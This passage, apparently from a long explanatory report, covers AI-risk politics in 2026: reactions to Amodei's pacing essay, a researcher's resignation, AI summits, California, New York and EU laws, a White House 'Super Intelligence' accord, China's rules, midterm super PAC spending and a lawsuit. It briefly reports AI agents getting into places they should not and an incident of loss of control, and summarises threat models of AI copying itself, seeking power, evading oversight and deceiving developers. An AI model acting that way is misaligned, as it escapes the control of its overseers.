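They also estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is compatible with Amodei's claim that six weeks is a long time. A company can lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but the field hardly slows if competitors carry on and the company's own smaller experiments continue. The delay is a sacrifice, which is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it would matter much more for safety if other companies did the same.

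Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that the essay's opening asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This premise separates Amodei from his more worried readers. Pacing is enough if companies can make the risk very small within a year or two of careful work, and a pause would then delay cures for little benefit. But if nobody knows how to do that yet, as Hubinger had said of Anthropic in September, a slower pace may only postpone the problem.

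### Did Coxon cause any of this?

AI seems to have been on more people's minds after Coxon resigned. Researchers call this salience, which is distinct from people's opinions of a subject. Johnston, linking to a post by the pollster David Shor, reports that surveys by Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, suggest AI's salience rose more in one week than in the whole of the past year. Few voters had named AI as a top issue in early summer, so even a rise that fast could have left it ranked well below the cost of living. A rise in salience also need not change opinions, and Quinnipiac's measure of whether people expected AI to do them more harm than good had barely moved since March.

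We also cannot attribute the whole rise to Coxon. The public heard about his post, Hubinger's reply, Amodei's essay, falling share prices and Trump's six posts within seven days. A pollster who interviewed people daily could compare September 9 to 11, after the resignation but before the essay, with the days that followed. Even then, some of the effect of the German wiki reports would be mixed up with Coxon's, because they had appeared only days before the resignation.

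Anthropic had promised a statement on pacing before Coxon went public, and neither of the two reasons in Amodei's essay is the resignation. The essay's appearance four days after the resignation is therefore weak evidence that Coxon forced Amodei to act. Coxon may have affected the date or the tone, or made it harder for Anthropic to say something bland. Only people at the company could establish that, for instance by comparing drafts from before and after September 8.

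Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. It may have spread because Coxon had just left a leading company and given up money to do so, because a senior colleague backed him within a day, or because the summer's incidents had made runaway AI easier to imagine. But Daniel Kokotajlo had also risked a great deal of money when he left OpenAI in 2024, and his departure drew far less attention. The obvious difference is the incidents of summer 2026, though two cases are too few to separate their effect from that of everything else that had changed in two years.

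Luck may have played a large part too. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues let thousands of people download songs by unknown bands. They split some of the participants into eight groups and showed each group only its own members' download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other song could easily be a hit in one group and a failure in another. Posts on X spread in a similar way, because people see what others have already shared. If Coxon had posted the same words on another day, they might have reached only a few thousand people.

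## What governments and candidates did: laws, summits and elections

Governments had been holding international summits on advanced AI for three years when Amodei asked for new laws in November 2026. The warnings in official documents are usually much broader than the duties, because a minister gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration about catastrophe, while someone drafting a law has to decide which companies must do what and what happens if they don't.

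### From safety to impact: four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not mention extinction. It also covers bias and privacy, so governments with different concerns could each find theirs in the text. The declaration required the signatories only to continue discussions.

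In London on the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued that the word "existential" should cover present harms too. She gave the example of an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Ministers there listed severe risks in more detail than at Bletchley, including help for terrorists seeking chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission.

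France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement on access to AI, its environmental cost, its effect on work and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain's government, by contrast, complained that the text contained too little on national security and lacked practical detail.

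Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich, along with a new team to study criminal misuse such as fraud and child abuse images. The new name fits the misuse framing better, because "security" suggests an enemy while "safety" also covers accidents. The institute's work changed less than its name did, and that summer it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which concerns how AI systems behave rather than how criminals use them. The American government also dropped "safety" in June 2025, when it turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

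India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the series in a developing country. More than 80 governments, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits, skills and computing power more widely. It included a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

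The subject of the summits had clearly moved from danger to benefit, but this is weak evidence that any one government had stopped worrying, because the host sets the agenda. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and India wanted access for poorer countries.

### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he had vetoed a stricter bill. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

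- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first is misuse, the second could be misuse or loss of control, and the last is loss of control. The definition excludes bias, lost jobs and surveillance, no matter how many people they affect.

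The duties are mostly about disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A company may still release a model it thinks is dangerous if doing so is consistent with its own plan. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception.

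The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of the text with wording modelled on California's. The amended law dropped the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect in January 2027.

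The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a much wider definition. "Systemic risk" is the risk that the most capable general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

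That definition does not name loss of control. The idea appears in the Act's preamble, which repeats almost word for word the non-binding Bletchley summit's phrase about alignment with human intent. A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duties. Companies that sign the European Commission's more specific code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

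| Law | Misuse | Loss of control | Present harms | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Named | Named | Left out | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Named | Named | Left out | Similar to California's, with faster reports |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Named in the preamble and code | Named in the preamble and code | Partly covered, through fundamental rights and society | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents |

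Europe deals with most present harms in another part of the same Act, which restricts AI in hiring, lending and policing and bans a few uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those restrictions by more than a year, while the rules on systemic risk stayed on schedule. None of the three laws contains the word "extinction", but a threshold of 50 casualties includes it.

### Washington adopts "Super Intelligence"

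President Trump's preface to the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), also known as the AI Action Plan, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan seeks faster construction of data centres and fewer rules. It tells the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it also proposes testing leading models for threats to national security, screening people who order synthetic DNA, and funding research on how to control AI. Under this optimistic framing, present harms lost the most attention, while misuse remained a concern and loss of control became a research topic. Nearly all the plan's instructions are for government departments, not companies.

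Policymakers again addressed some present harms in 2026. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* proposed legislation on children's safety, electricity bills near data centres and artists' copyright, but these were still only proposals in July. The White House also wanted federal law to override state AI laws it considered burdensome, which could include California's and New York's.

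On September 29, about two weeks after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, he and the heads of leading companies presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

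That description fits the tone, but the contents owe something to the people Trump had been mocking. The commitments include protection against AI systems getting into places they should not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done that in July. Officials had adopted part of the remedy sought by people worried about loss of control, but not their account of the problem. At the same event, Trump also promised to expand data centres rapidly despite local opposition. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

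No law obliges the companies to keep their commitments. A headline from the website Deadline, reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), quoted the phrase "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Reuters later reported, on December 3, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are settled.

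Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for all AI and "will not acknowledge" the old terms (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Existing definitions remain in place for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). However, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

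Politico reported that the aim was to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The order leaves people who want to prohibit superintelligence but keep ordinary AI without a distinct word for what they oppose. Because the government's new term also covers ordinary tools such as spam filters, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI. The rebranding could also backfire, since most voters in that month's Bryson Gillette survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though they had in mind something far beyond today's products.

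Federal agencies have been slow to adopt the new term. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some were still writing "AI" in December, and that Trump called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". On December 4 he defended the name as more accurate, then added, "Sometimes it might be too super." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had meanwhile been using "superintelligence" in its older sense, to warn that people might not be able to control AI that improves itself without limits.

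### China's rules and China's warnings

China's government has written some of the most explicit official language about loss of control, but its binding rules are mainly about what chatbots tell the public today. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid producing content that threatens state power, and take steps to prevent discrimination. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules serve censorship as well as consumer protection.

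In the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which has no legal force, a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The argument resembles Bostrom's. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In both China and the United States, official rhetoric was a poor guide to what companies had to do. Chinese officials described a machine takeover, but what they regulated was speech. American officials spoke of dominance and later obtained voluntary controls.

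### What reaches legislators, and what the public wants from them

Legislators sometimes reinterpret one framing as another. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs.

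One exchange can't show how common this is, but an experiment offers better evidence about what catches legislators' attention. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email 7,355 American state legislators. Some emails contained a story about AI and others contained expert information. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office opened the linked material or signed up for an event. Stories worked about as well as expert information. This doesn't show that stories change votes, but it suggests that an advocate with a vivid case and no statistics can at least get a legislative office's attention.

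Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials worried mostly about present harms. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, along with benefits for innovation and infrastructure. Republicans moved to majority support for regulation between the two surveys, though Democrats still supported it more strongly. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

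World Health Organization reports show the same preference for practical subjects. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) examines all eight reports that the organization published between 2021 and 2024 on the future of health technology. It sorts each reference to AI into "strong" narratives, about superintelligence, existential risk or sweeping transformation, and "weak" ones, about particular uses in particular settings. Strong narratives were rare and appeared in introductions, where they helped explain why the subject was urgent. The reports then turned to data quality, bias and equipment. Tucker did the coding alone, and a health agency can be expected to focus on health, but many laws and declarations also follow a dramatic opening with modest contents.

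Citizens seem to want regulation to put safety ahead of innovation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of being picked.

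Safety raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much, and respondents slightly preferred government control and international rules. People chose safety in every country, but in China the difference could have been due to chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else, which may matter because most legislators come from that group.

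Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy matches public preferences least well. The later Accord has the same problem because it leaves companies largely in charge. But "safety" in the experiment referred to AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents could choose it because they feared losing a job or being shot by a drone that fires too readily, so the results don't measure support for laws against superintelligence. The proposals also didn't include any costs.

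Support for AI regulation may depend on what people think of the rules already planned. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements was closely tied to voting intention and to views on whether the EU's planned rules were too strict, appropriate or too weak. The second link is unsurprising, because calling the rules too weak is almost the same as supporting legal requirements. People who were aware of the EU's plans also tended to be interested in AI and to look for information about it.

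### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may accept unlimited donations, fought over AI policy in the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It raised $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic.

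Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, though Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself. Such a condition has limited effect, because using Anthropic's money for other expenses can free up the nonprofit's remaining money for campaigns.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. By Sledge's count, the super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of their primary spending. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him.

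Bores lost, although his side had spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one critic out of Congress but will probably face another there. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

After that, the industry became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

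### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns funded by the two networks and found that many did not mention AI at all. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's movement) and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also supported or attacked Trump depending on the audience. The donors cared about AI policy but evidently doubted that voters would choose a candidate because of it.

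The industry did argue about AI elsewhere. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, ran a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a *WIRED* article excerpted by Tech Oversight (2026). The campaign repeated Andreessen's argument about competition. An agency employee told *WIRED* that the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

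Candidates who brought up AI mostly attacked technology companies and data centres. For *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter regulation of those companies, searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries from July to October. It found such messages in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The candidates usually argued that data centres push up the cost of living or that technology companies had bought favours from Republicans. In Alaska, for instance, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills. A few candidates warned of AI's dangers more generally or called for a pause on new data centres.

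The search terms partly determined this result. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not for "extinction" or "superintelligence", so its count can't show how often candidates talked about losing control of AI. A race also counted if it had a single matching advertisement, even one about online safety with no connection to AI. The group has an interest in showing that its cause wins elections. It estimated total spending on these messages at $60 million.

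It makes a good point about the advertisements, however. Campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it, so more than a hundred of them probably had some evidence that criticising data centres would win support. This fits the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which warnings about jobs and children did better than warnings about extinction. Electricity bills are an even more concrete concern than jobs or children.

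### What the results can show

In the competitive general-election race where the AI industry spent the most, the candidate it backed lost. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". A newer conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. In Kansas it had paid for one of the few advertisements that openly promoted AI. The advertisement warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit.

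Headlines about a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" exaggerate the AI industry's share of the losses. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the next morning, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race. AI money in the defeats it lists totals only about $7 million. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White also warned against the industries' own boasts, because a committee that donates to near-certain winners can claim a high success rate without having changed any results.

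Supporters of regulation had mixed results too. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in *Time*, credited anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win Congress. That anger may well have helped, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats also won races where AI was not an issue. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, as expected in a bad year for Republicans, whoever paid for their advertisements.

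Ballot measures are better evidence than candidate elections, because voters decide on the subject itself. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such votes, according to Stan. Places where residents organise a vote probably have more opposition than most, so the figure overstates national hostility. The votes also concern buildings, electricity and water, and a voter can reject a data centre in her own town but accept one elsewhere.

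### A lawsuit built on the companies' warnings

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a step no legislature had taken. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes statements by company leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

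California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later over a past attack. The nonprofits' case is much harder to prove because they are asking for protection from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Under the state's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must also show that they themselves have lost money or property.

The case puts the executives in an awkward position. They could tell the court that their warnings were exaggerated, which would support critics who always called them marketing. They could also stand by the warnings and argue, as Amodei does, that if one careful company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. That argument is weaker against a lawsuit that names five leading American companies, though it still applies to Chinese competitors. If the plaintiffs make progress, lawyers may advise other worried executives to say nothing, and the public would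 lose one of its sources of information about what the companies fear.
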